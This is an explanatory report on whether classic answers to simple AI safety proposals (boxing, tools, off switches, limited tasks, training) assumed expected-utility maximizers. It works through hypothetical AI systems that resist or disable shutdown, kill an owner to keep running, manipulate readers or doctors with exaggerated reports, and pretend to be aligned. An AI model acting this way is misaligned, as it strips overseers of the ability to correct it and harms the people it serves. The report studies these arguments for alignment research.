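# Did the classic replies to simple AI alignment proposals assume expected-utility maximizers?

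## What is the dispute, and what is an expected-utility maximizer?

AI alignment is research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend. For two decades, newcomers have offered short suggestions for making such systems safe ("simple proposals"), usually of the form "why not just ...?", and people in the field have had standard answers. In this report, "classic replies" are the answers that were standard before 2022. Starting in 2022, a group of critics argued that the classic replies assumed an AI that pursues a single goal as far as it can, and that the systems companies train need not be like that.

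One simple proposal is that operators should turn an AI off if it starts to do harm. Alexander (2016), in *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to AI risk for lay readers, replied with the example of a machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. The machine would calculate no more digits once turned off, so Alexander argued that it would work hard to stop people from turning it off. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), asked why a system that tends to bring about some result should take every effective opportunity to bring it about. Grace's point was general, but it also applies to the off switch, because a machine could calculate digits of pi all day without being disposed to guard its power supply.

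Alexander's answer contains two arguments that make different assumptions about the machine. One is about an entity "fixated" on digits of pi. The other comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who held that agents with very different final goals would share some subgoals, among them staying in existence, keeping their goals and gaining power. This thesis, called instrumental convergence, is not stated in terms of maximizing. *The shutdown problem*, a later philosophical paper, makes a similarly modest claim that many goals give an agent a reason to prevent shutdown, because the agent can achieve them better if it keeps running. Critics of the classic replies mostly target the fixated machine. Defenders fall back on the modest version, and much of the argument since 2022 has been about whether that version holds without assuming a fixated machine.

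### The parties

The proposals and replies appeared in several places. The most influential was the book *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, from which Alexander loosely adapted the FAQ. Others were beginners' question threads and long posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Besides the off switch, the *Superintelligence FAQ* considers proposals to seal the machine in a cave with no internet connection, to test it while it is still weak, to give it rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and to tell it to work out what people want and do that. Alexander found hidden difficulties in nearly all of them. He hoped for a superintelligence that understands and shares human morality, but the FAQ describes even this as an AI that one could still treat as having an open-ended maximizing goal, like the dangerous ones.

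Along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known authors on the classic side. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restates the case for a general audience. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticizes one of the book's central arguments at length.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope led the critics. Turner had earlier been in the other camp, and had worked out mathematical conditions under which agents tend to seek power. Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when Filan (2023) interviewed him about shard theory, which he and Turner developed. Filan introduced it as a perspective on alignment based on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. Pope also wrote with Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, under the name "AI optimism", arguing that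 people will find AI systems fairly easy to control. Grace belongs to neither school, and wrote the 2022 essay as a list of gaps in the standard case, some of which others might be able to fill.

The defenders include Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Some defenders say the classic replies require only that the AI plans. Others concede that a trained AI may start out as a jumble of impulses but expect it to become more like a maximizer over time.

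### Expected utility

Expected utility is a way of scoring an action whose result is uncertain. The score is the sum of the possible outcomes' values to the agent, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The pi machine will serve as an example. In Alexander's version it can calculate one trillion digits in the year it has, or it can try to take over a supercomputer two hundred times as fast. Suppose that the takeover has a 10% chance of working, that the operators shut the machine down for good if it fails, and that each digit is worth the same to the machine. Leaving aside the time the attempt costs, and counting in trillions of digits:

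- carry on as before: 1 × 1 = 1
- attempt the takeover: 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0 = 20

A machine that maximizes expected utility attempts the takeover, even though it will probably end up with nothing. It would make the attempt at any chance of success above half a percent.

If the machine chose in the same way but valued only the first trillion digits, a successful takeover would be worth 1 instead of 200. The attempt would then score 0.1, and the machine would carry on quietly. Alexander called a goal with a clear endpoint "closed-ended" and a goal of doing something as much as possible "open-ended". In this example, the danger arises only when an open-ended goal is combined with maximization.

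If an action leads to outcome *o* with probability *p*(*o*), and the agent's utility function *u* assigns that outcome the value *u*(*o*), then the action's expected utility is the sum of *p*(*o*) × *u*(*o*) over all outcomes. An expected-utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility under one fixed utility function. The probabilities are usually the agent's own degrees of belief, so an agent with false beliefs can do very badly and still be a maximizer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility notes that the formalism works equally well with objective chances, or with the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

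Why would anyone expect a mind to work this way? The usual answer starts from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. They began with preferences between gambles, with no utilities in sight, and laid down four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent between them.
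- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

They proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

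The proof assigns utility 1 to the agent's best outcome and 0 to its worst. The utility of any outcome B in between is the probability of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good as B. For example, if the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the utility of B is 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a gamble exists. Completeness guarantees that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity keeps those comparisons consistent. Independence means that replacing B with its matching gamble inside a larger gamble doesn't change the agent's preferences. After enough replacements, every option is a gamble between best and worst, and the agent prefers whichever gives the best outcome the higher probability.

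The theorem is a conditional, so it gives no reason to think that any particular agent, human or artificial, meets the axioms. Philosophers mostly discuss whether a rational agent *ought* to meet them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Cambridge University Press) defends the axioms by arguing that an agent who breaks them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. It finds such arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but just short of compelling for continuity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility remains the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but it faces four major challenges: infinite or unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The second bears directly on completeness. The alignment dispute depends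 instead on whether the AI systems that people build *will* meet the axioms, or come close enough for the classic replies to apply.

### How AI systems get their behaviour

Nobody writes a utility function into a modern language model. The model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. These numbers start out more or less random. A training algorithm measures how wrong the network's output is on some examples, changes each number slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong, and repeats this with more examples. A language model is first trained in this way to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing.

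Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the network acts and an algorithm strengthens some behaviours over others based on a number called the reward. Knox, in a university lecture, gives two textbook examples. In one, the learner crosses a grid toward a goal and receives a reward of −1 at every step, so shorter routes score better. In the other, it plays a board game and receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning from human feedback adapts this method to tasks that have no built-in score. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its prediction is used as the reward.

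Knox defines a reinforcement-learning algorithm as one that tries to learn behaviour that increases its long-term accumulation of reward. This total is called "return", and Knox lists "utility" as the equivalent term in utility theory. That training increases reward does not imply that the trained system maximizes reward, though the equivalent terms make the two claims easy to confuse. The algorithm adjusts the network to increase reward, but the finished network might come to value reward itself, or things that regularly accompanied reward in training, or it might have nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

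### Four assumptions a reply might make

Grace pointed out that "goal-directed" is a vague term, and that the vagueness matters. Commercial demand, the training process and an agent's own efforts to tidy up its preferences might each produce goal-directed AI. It is not clear that any of them produces the particular kind that would try to control everything. An author can thus argue for goal-directedness in a mild sense and then draw conclusions that hold only in an extreme one. The remedy is to ask, of each classic reply, how much it has to assume about the AI. From the strongest assumption to the weakest, the candidates are:

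1. The AI is an explicit maximizer. It computes the expected utility of its options under a utility function represented inside it, and takes the best.
2. The AI is an as-if maximizer. Whatever happens inside it, its choices are the ones that a maximizer of some utility function would make.
3. The AI is a planner. It picks actions by predicting their consequences, and it aims at outcomes well beyond the task in front of it.
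4. The AI is merely competent. It gets long and difficult tasks done, by whatever means.

No real system is literally an explicit maximizer of anything very complicated. Grace observes that the calculation is intractable, so any physical thing with goals, including a person, is at most a "pseudo-agent", which pushes toward its goals without maximizing. Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat that also works the windows. A system far along the spectrum buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to hold one room at 68 degrees. If a classic reply needs an explicit maximizer, the closest real system it could apply to is one near that far end.

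The as-if assumption looks much safer, but it can be empty, because some utility function fits any behavior. For example, a utility function could assign 1 to exactly the movements a machine makes and 0 to all others. Any object, even a rock, maximizes a function built this way from its own movements. *Money-Pump Arguments* raises a parallel worry that every sequence of choices is rationally permissible if outcomes may be described as finely as one likes. The as-if assumption predicts something only if the utility function concerns something out in the world, such as digits of pi or money, and stays the same across situations.

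A planner need not have a single utility function. It might be unable to rank some pairs of options, or follow rules that it won't break for any gain. In the post *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes distinguishes preferences about the state of the world in the distant future from preferences that can depend on anything, including what happens while the AI carries out its plan. The distinction matters for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. For Byrnes, a corrigible AI doesn't interfere with its off switch, and repairs the switch if it breaks. Byrnes sees very good reasons to expect powerful future systems to act on preferences about the distant future, and criticizes people who think they can build a general AI that never does. This position still allows such a system to have other preferences as well.

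An as-if maximizer need not be a planner in this far-reaching sense. Grace gives the example of a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them, and so has no reason to gather resources to invest in better chess. The order of the list holds for the maximizers discussed in the classic replies, whose goals were open-ended.

At the weak end, Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes, which tidies a house or runs someone's social media account. It works in its usual surroundings, but it does not look for strange new ways to tidy the house and has no tendency to become a more consistent agent. Grace would not expect it to cope reliably with novel circumstances, so defenders can reply that if the jobs people want done are long and full of surprises, an AI may have to plan to do them. Grace's picture of a future economy already includes some planning.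 Its AI systems work to make Walmart profitable, draw up strategies and forecast the market, but never try to manipulate everyone's brains with nanotechnology, because their makers did not design them to behave that way. The critics think training can produce AI that plans only within such a role, and that it can stay that way. The defenders doubt that it would keep to the role once it became capable enough to recognise options outside it.

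## Did the replies to boxes, tools, off switches and limited tasks assume a maximizer?

Four of the oldest simple proposals restrict what an AI may do without changing its aims. Engineers could lock the machine in a box and let only answers out, have it draw up plans for people to carry out, keep an off switch within reach, or give it a small task with a definite end. The classic replies to these proposals did not all assume the same kind of machine.

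*AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's argument as a forecast, splits the thesis that AI systems would protect themselves and seek resources into two claims. The weak claim is that an ordinary AI design could turn out this way, and the strong claim is that it very likely would. The assessment finds strong evidence for the weak claim in Omohundro's paper. One conceivable design is enough to support the weak claim, but the strong claim needs an assumption that covers nearly every design. Expected-utility maximization often served as that assumption.

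### Boxes and oracles

Boxing an AI means running it on an isolated computer, so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel such as text on a screen. The alignment literature calls an AI that only answers questions an "oracle". A doctor might ask a boxed oracle how to treat a disease, read the answer and decide what to do.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined this proposal in a 2012 paper on controlling oracles. They found difficulties with the control methods they considered, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

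Part of the worry about boxing is that a text channel leads to a person, who can make mistakes or be persuaded. In *AGI Ruin*, a long 2022 list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky argues that boxing can work only on relatively weak systems because "the human operators are not secure systems". He compares the operators to people of the thirteenth century who study the design of an air conditioner. They could follow every part of the drawing and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the device exploits laws of physics that they don't know. Human minds are also poorly understood, as optical illusions and hypnosis suggest, so a much smarter system might influence a reader in ways the reader would not recognise even afterwards.

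Yudkowsky also argues in the same list that an oracle is most useful when it proposes something people could not have worked out, and that in those cases people cannot trace all the consequences before they act on it. If they could, he says, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

This part of the reply doesn't mention a utility function, or even a goal. A merely competent system could produce answers that nobody can check, though such an answer may simply be wrong. If an oracle proposes a drug and has made an ordinary mistake, a laboratory test will often catch it. If the oracle chose the drug because it would pass the tests and do something else later, the tests are less likely to catch the problem, because the oracle planned for them.

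The other part of the worry, about motive, does need an assumption about the AI. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had taken the motive for granted. He read their paper as treating an oracle as "an agent trapped in a box", with a basic drive or utility function that its keepers had to contain (Karnofsky 2012, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*). Armstrong's slide deck *AI safety* shows where the motive came from. It lists nine proposals, including a boxed oracle, a tool and a satisficing AI, under the statement that AI is effective at unbounded unfriendly goals, with "(probably)" beneath it. Anyone who starts from that statement will see a box as a way to confine an AI that wants to escape. The slides list a "goalless oracle" separately, so Armstrong had evidently considered an oracle with no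 reason to escape.

The reply that a boxed AI would try to get out does not depend on the AI being an expected-utility maximizer. An AI has reason to try if it plans, has some aims beyond the question it was asked, and has keepers who stand in the way of those aims. The reply does depend on planning. An oracle that produces good answers and has no aims beyond them has no reason to talk its way out, though its readers still need a way to check its answers.

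### Tools instead of agents

Karnofsky proposed building a system that had no agent to confine. He modeled it on Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program would lead it to trick the driver, because its scores don't depend on whether the driver follows the advice.

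Karnofsky wrote that a tool and an agent differ by one instruction. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its probable results, and other actions that scored well. Programmers can choose which of these second instructions to write wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software. If the tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why, and wait for someone to collect it.

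The objection that the classic replies assumed too much is much older than shard theory. Karnofsky raised it alongside his proposal. He conceded that one could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, "as to any set of actions", but denied that any single quantity was driving the program, in effect distinguishing an as-if maximizer from an explicit one. He also pointed out that Omohundro's paper on AI drives had defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, which built the disputed premise into the definition. Drexler (2019) made a similar complaint seven years later in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He wrote that studies of superintelligent systems had typically cast AI as the mind of a "rational utility-directed agent", an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers.

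Karnofsky quotes an answer that Yudkowsky had already given. Yudkowsky held that an AI needs goals to decide how to think: what knowledge to acquire, how to pick one response out of all the possible ones, and how to improve its own code. Karnofsky found this vague. Google Maps also picks one response out of a great many, and no one thinks it has dangerous goals.

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky later in 2012 was more specific. It argued that a programmer would have to turn "show the user a plan", which sounds harmless in English, into a procedure. The tool would have to model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs would match the facts after each possible explanation, and select an explanation on that basis. It would then be choosing its outputs by their effects on a person. Yudkowsky repeated a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of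 a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. If the designers instead score explanations by how well things turn out for the patient, a useful falsehood can score higher than the truth.

The important choice, as a comment under Karnofsky's text points out, is whether the tool predicts what would happen if people carried out a plan or what would happen if the tool displayed it. Suppose a hospital asks which of two treatments to use. Treatment A cures 80% of the patients who receive it, but doctors distrust it and would adopt it only half the time. Treatment B cures 60%, and doctors would always adopt it. Without treatment nobody recovers.

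- If the tool asks what happens when doctors carry out the plan, A scores 80 and B scores 60, so it reports A.
- If it asks what happens when it displays the report, an honest report on A scores 40 and an honest report on B scores 60. An exaggerated report on A, which would win over every doctor, scores 80.

A tool of the second kind misleads its users, even without seeking power or planning beyond the report. As Karnofsky claimed, a tool of the first kind has no incentive to mislead them. Which kind a system is depends on what its designers or its training made it score, not on whether it can act directly.

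Even the first kind of tool can produce a bad plan. Another commenter imagined a user who asks for peace on earth and is told to "press Enter for achieving peace". The user does, and two years later the only sound is crickets. The harm comes from a search that ranked plans by a crude measure, and the user was supposed to be the safeguard. Yudkowsky doubted that users could do this job. A full explanation of why Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommended a move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

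This reply assumed a tool that plans, but not one that finds the best possible answer. Yudkowsky said explicitly that a tool for open-ended problems would come nowhere near it, and that even Google Maps does not check every route. What a more general tool produced would depend partly on how it scored plans and partly on which plans its search could easily invent. He used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to arrive at a program that can solve any position in 20. A tool that did better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. Such a tool is a planner, and Karnofsky had already granted most of this in his proposal, since the tool's first instruction was to find the action that maximizes a parameter.

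The reply is much weaker when applied to a merely competent system. A program that answers by recalling how people have solved similar problems has not searched through strange plans or chosen its words for their effect. It may be less useful on problems that no one has solved, which is why Yudkowsky expected people to want a more capable system.

Several of Karnofsky's readers replied instead that people would turn tools into agents because agents are faster and more useful. This reply assumes nothing about the AI's preferences. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a later look back at the exchange, judged both sides "fairly wrong" because AI had become far more general than the tool side expected but had remained extremely non-agentic, which surprised the writer. It was written before companies began selling their language models as agents that work through long tasks,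 so its verdict no longer counts against those who expected agents.

### The off switch

Of these classic replies, the one to the off switch is most closely tied to the maximizer. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, including self-protection, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them.

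In the transcript of the accompanying conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) opened with the warning that even a chess robot would resist being turned off. The talk then defined an intelligent system broadly, as one that takes the actions it considers most likely to accomplish some goal, whether it is built from neural networks or theorem provers. Omohundro argued that such a system will want to improve itself, and that it must make its goals clear to do so safely. Because real situations involve conflicting goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers, the system needs a way to weigh them, and a utility function provides one. Omohundro then appealed to the argument that an agent is open to exploitation if it does not behave like an expected-utility maximizer, and proceeded "on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational". The talk explained why the chess robot would resist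 only after these steps. A robot that has been switched off plays no more chess, so being off has very low utility, and the robot will act strongly to prevent it.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version on Omohundro's website, draws the conclusion from "expected utility maximization". It adds that if the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it will be motivated to stop the owner permanently, because nothing in a simple chess utility function counts against murder. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues without a utility function that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play while turned off, you should try to stay on. The post extends the drives to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including companies, insect hives and bacteria.

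The short version is a persuasive argument that the robot has a reason to stay on, but it doesn't establish how that reason compares with any others the robot has. A company has a reason to avoid being shut down, but most companies do not attack the court that orders it. The 2013 robot turns to killing because it has only one goal, has nothing to weigh against that goal, and is disposed to take whichever action scores highest.

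#### The sum

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and a co-author (2015) formalized the argument in *Corrigibility*. They studied "expected utility maximizers" with a shutdown button, and asked what utility function would make such an agent accept the button without trying to control whether it was pressed. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again.

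Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if it is shut down. There is a 10% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can disable the button, but doing so would lower its utility by 0.5.

- leave the button alone: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- disable the button: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5

An expected-utility maximizer disables the button.

Making shutdown more attractive reduces the agent's incentive to disable the button, but some incentive remains whenever shutdown is worth less than 5. By disabling the button, the agent loses 0.5 in the nine cases out of ten where nobody would have pressed it, or 0.45 on average. In the remaining case it gains 9.5 minus the value of shutdown. If shutdown is worth 5, that gain is 4.5, and a tenth of it is also 0.45, so the agent breaks even. The first theorem in Soares and colleagues generalizes this result: for any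 action that makes a press less likely at some loss to the agent, there is a value of shutdown below which the agent will take that action.

Their second theorem covers the opposite case, in which the agent prefers to be shut down. If shutdown is worth 20, carrying on as usual yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, while getting the programmers to press the button yields close to 20. An agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that someone else will press it. In this example, shutdown must be worth exactly 10 for the agent to have no incentive to cause or prevent it, and that value changes whenever the agent's prospects do. If the agent won a lottery and could expect more from carrying on, it would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

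*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had proposed making an AI indifferent to whether it is destroyed, so that it has no reason to seize the detonator from a person ready to destroy it if it defects. Soares and colleagues tested a variant in which a correction term always makes the expected value of being shut down equal to that of carrying on. The agent then has no incentive to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. They proved, however, that until the button is pressed the agent behaves as if it were certain that no press would come, and this has strange results.

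If the agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because it plans as though the command will never come. The same planning can lead it to cause its own shutdown. If a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent will instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads and the agent values that arrangement at 10.

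The paper also rejects penalizing the agent for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for tricks the penalty didn't cover. The paper compares this repair to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. It also rejects making the agent uncertain about its goal so that it listens to people. An agent trying to learn what satisfies humans might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

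Later researchers defended a more careful version of this second repair, in which the AI treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is about to do something bad. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) accepted that such an AI has an incentive to follow shutdown instructions as long as they carry information about which actions are valuable, but gave examples in which errors in the reward function remove that incentive. This gap is serious because the people who most need a working switch are those who have made a programming error.

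#### Which step fails for other systems

The difference between 9 and 9.5 leads the agent to disable the button only if it represents the button and disabling it as something it could do, compares the two courses of action by how much of its task gets finished, and takes the better one even for a gain of half a point. An ideal maximizer facing this choice does all three by definition.

A planner will often get through the first two steps but may stop at the third. It might have a rule against touching the button, care about its programmers' consent as well as the task, or treat half a point as too small to bother with. Only a rule or a concern that holds up when the stakes rise gives much protection. If the finished task were worth 1,000 points and the cost stayed the same, disabling the button would gain the planner 99.5 points.

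Grace's house-tidying machine runs on if-then reflexes and never considers disabling its switch, so it never compares 9 with 9.5. An observer could work out both figures, but they wouldn't affect what the machine does. Soares and colleagues did not dispute this. They wrote that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, and that problems arise only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the programmers.

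Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) bases an objection to Omohundro on the same step. A chess program searches among chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search space. More computing power would let it search deeper, but unplugging and theft are not among the moves it searches. This is surely right for chess programs. The post then raises the obvious rejoinder about algorithms with a wider search space, and a system that operates a computer is one of these. Its search space includes ordinary commands for stopping other programs, and a shutdown script is such a program.

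Designers can also misjudge how wide the search space is. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the circuit board's tracks as a radio that picked up signals from nearby personal computers. The algorithm had no model of the room and no goals concerning it. The episode is evidence that a search can find options its designers never thought of, but not that a search will come to protect itself.

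The off-switch reply's strong conclusion therefore depends on both maximization and a utility function in which nothing offsets the loss from shutdown. For a planner, the reply establishes only a reason to resist shutdown, which designers would have to counteract. Arbital's *Shutdown problem*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, notes that even a goal like bringing the user coffee implies avoiding shutdown. A reason to resist still matters for safety, since Omohundro described the drives only as tendencies that would be present unless someone counteracted them.

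### Limited tasks

If open-ended goals are the problem, an obvious suggestion is to give the AI a limited one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed an AI that manages a factory and aims to make as many paperclips as possible, with disastrous results for everything else whose atoms it could use. He then considered the goal of making exactly one million paperclips.

Bostrom answered that the AI might not stop at a million. It can never be certain that it has reached the target, since it may have miscounted or its sensors may be faulty. Suppose its utility function assigns 1 to having made the million paperclips and 0 to anything else. The expected utility of a course of action is then its probability of success. Suppose that probability is 0.99 after the first count. A recount would raise it to 0.999, and better sensors might then raise it to 0.9999. The gains keep shrinking but never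 reach zero, and nothing else the AI could do has any value under this utility function. A maximizer will therefore keep checking for as long as it can, and will take over whatever resources help it to check.

The same reasoning applies to the machine from the *Superintelligence FAQ* that valued only its first trillion digits of pi. It carried on quietly because it was certain to reach them in the time it had. If it thought there was a 1% chance of a power cut, it would have a reason to secure a spare generator, and then a second one. A closed-ended goal limits how much the AI wants to produce without limiting how much it will do to make sure it succeeds.

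This reply depends heavily on maximization, and on a utility function that ignores effort. If the recount used resources that the AI valued at 0.01, the AI would stop at 0.99 rather than recount for a gain of 0.009. The designers' difficulty is deciding what the utility function should penalize. The use of electricity and steel is easy to include, but the list would also need harm to people, the loss of a forest and the breaking of a promise. Choosing a small task was supposed to spare the designers that work. Armstrong lists the need to code all human moral concepts as one of the flaws of the proposals on the slides.

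A different remedy is to drop maximization. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, such as any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing the million paperclips. It makes the paperclips, counts them once, is 99% sure it has succeeded, and stops. Bostrom's original argument relied on endless recounting, so it doesn't apply to this agent.

Bostrom and others considered this only a partial answer. The threshold determines which plans are acceptable, but not which acceptable plan the agent will choose. Running the factory for a week is acceptable, but so is seizing the country's steel supply and building ten more factories, which might have a 99.99% chance of success. A satisficer has no preference between the two, so it takes whichever its search reaches first. Armstrong's slides show a related flaw as an arrow from "satisficing" to "maximising", because a satisficer could meet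 its target by building a maximizer or rewriting itself as one.

How much this matters depends on how the AI searches for a plan. If it starts from the way people usually run factories, it will probably reach the ordinary plan long before it considers seizing the steel supply. If it searches more like the algorithm that turned a circuit board into a radio, nobody can predict what it will find first. The arguments against satisficers show that the threshold alone does not make an AI safe, but not that a satisficer is likely to do anything drastic. Without assuming a maximizer, they don't support the claim that a limited task *would* lead to unlimited effort.

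### Is it unnatural for a capable AI to accept correction?

By 2022 Yudkowsky had turned the failure to solve the shutdown problem into a general claim about intelligence. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* describes two ways to align an AI. Developers could build one that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, and let it act without further human input. Or they could build a corrigible one, which has imperfect aims but lets people correct it. Boxes, off switches and limited tasks all belong to this second approach. Yudkowsky thought the first approach was hopeless on a first attempt and the second somewhat less hopeless but still lethal.

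The argument against that approach is that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", since an AI given almost any task has a reason to avoid being shut down before finishing it. Yudkowsky also reports that MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown but does not try to cause it, and found none. An analogy with arithmetic explains why training would not help. A system that has done enough sums to learn the general structure of arithmetic could be trained to answer 555 when it adds 222 and 222. It may then give the false answer on problems like those in training, but on very different problems it will use its general skill instead.

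Critics can reply that MIRI's failure concerned idealized agents. In the 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function to give to an expected-utility maximizer and did not find one. They wrote that further solutions "may involve abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely", although they did not know what could replace it. They also expected the eventual account of corrigible reasoning to look nothing like theirs. Thornley, who wrote *The shutdown problem*, has since proposed agents that have no preference between certain options, which violates the completeness axiom. Byrnes's position also leaves room for a planner that wants to stay under human control. People often limit how they pursue their goals. Someone who wants to get rich but would never kill for money is still pursuing a long-term goal, and the refusal will rarely get in the way.

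The defence is that an ideal agent is a simplified picture of what any strong planner comes to resemble, just as a frictionless plane is a simplified picture of a real slope. Yudkowsky's claim is about consequentialist reasoning, the literature's term for planning, and the coffee example needs no utility function. But the argument goes further with the arithmetic analogy. The sum of 222 and 222 has one right answer, and a system that gets it wrong will run into contradictions elsewhere. Whether an agent should let people turn it off depends on what it values, and another item in *AGI Ruin* states that there are "unbounded degrees of freedom" in the choice of a utility function. The analogy therefore holds only if nearly all of those choices lead an agent to resist shutdown. That is plausible for agents that care only about how the world ends up, but much less so for agents that also care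 about how they get there, and Yudkowsky's list does not show that training must produce the first kind.

Yudkowsky adds that many lines of reasoning against accepting correction may appear only at high levels of intelligence. If so, good behaviour in a weaker system is poor evidence against the claim, and the claim, at least in this form, has to rest on theory. MIRI's theory was about maximizers.

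Of the four replies, only the one about limited tasks fails if the AI is not a maximizer. The off-switch reply becomes weaker, and the replies about boxes and tools assume only that the AI can plan.

| Proposal | Classic reply | What the reply assumed | Under the next weaker assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box it, or let it only answer questions | It would talk its way out or get harmful plans past its readers | A planner with aims beyond the question | A merely competent AI has no motive to escape, but people still cannot check some of its answers |
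| Build a tool | The search for good plans and explanations already carries the danger | A planner; Yudkowsky expected its answers to fall well short of the best | Mostly fails for a merely competent AI that does not search through new plans |
| Switch it off | It would disable the switch | A maximizer in the 2015 mathematics; any goal-seeker in Omohundro's 2016 version | A planner has a reason to resist, which its other preferences may outweigh |
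| Give it a small task | It would never be certain enough to stop | A maximizer whose utility function leaves out the cost of effort | Fails: a satisficing planner can stop, though it might still choose an extreme plan |

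## Did the replies to "just train it to be good" assume a maximizer?

Boxes, off switches and limited tasks restrict an AI whose aims might be bad. Two other simple proposals try to give an AI good aims. One is to tell a clever AI what people mean and leave it to work out the details. The other is to reward an AI for good behaviour until it behaves well unsupervised. Developers of language models now do both.

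The classic literature had four answers: the AI would understand people but not care about them, it would seize its own reward signal, it would learn to want something its trainers never intended, or it would pretend to be good for as long as pretending helped it. Authors often combined these answers, although the answers partly conflict. An AI that wants only its reward wants exactly what the training algorithm measures, so it has not learned some unrelated goal.

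### It would understand but not care

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) described an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until the future suits its user. The user defines a good future by writing a function that scores every possible future. Someone whose mother is stuck in a burning building might ask for her to be as far from the building as possible. An explosion that throws her body across the street would satisfy the request. The device also has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it scores extremely badly. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user just before they can reach the button, and that future scores very well.

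The pump has no mind, and the score alone determines which future it produces. It is close to a perfect maximizer of a function somebody wrote down, and the story illustrates how much such a function can leave out.

Language models made the story look dated, because the advice they give in the same emergency assumes that the mother should survive. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, outlined the dispute that followed. Some people said that MIRI had expected common sense to be very hard to get into an AI, that GPT-4 plainly had it, and that MIRI should therefore become more hopeful. People at MIRI answered that the argument had always been about getting an AI to *care* about human values, since a genie can know what its master means and still do something else.

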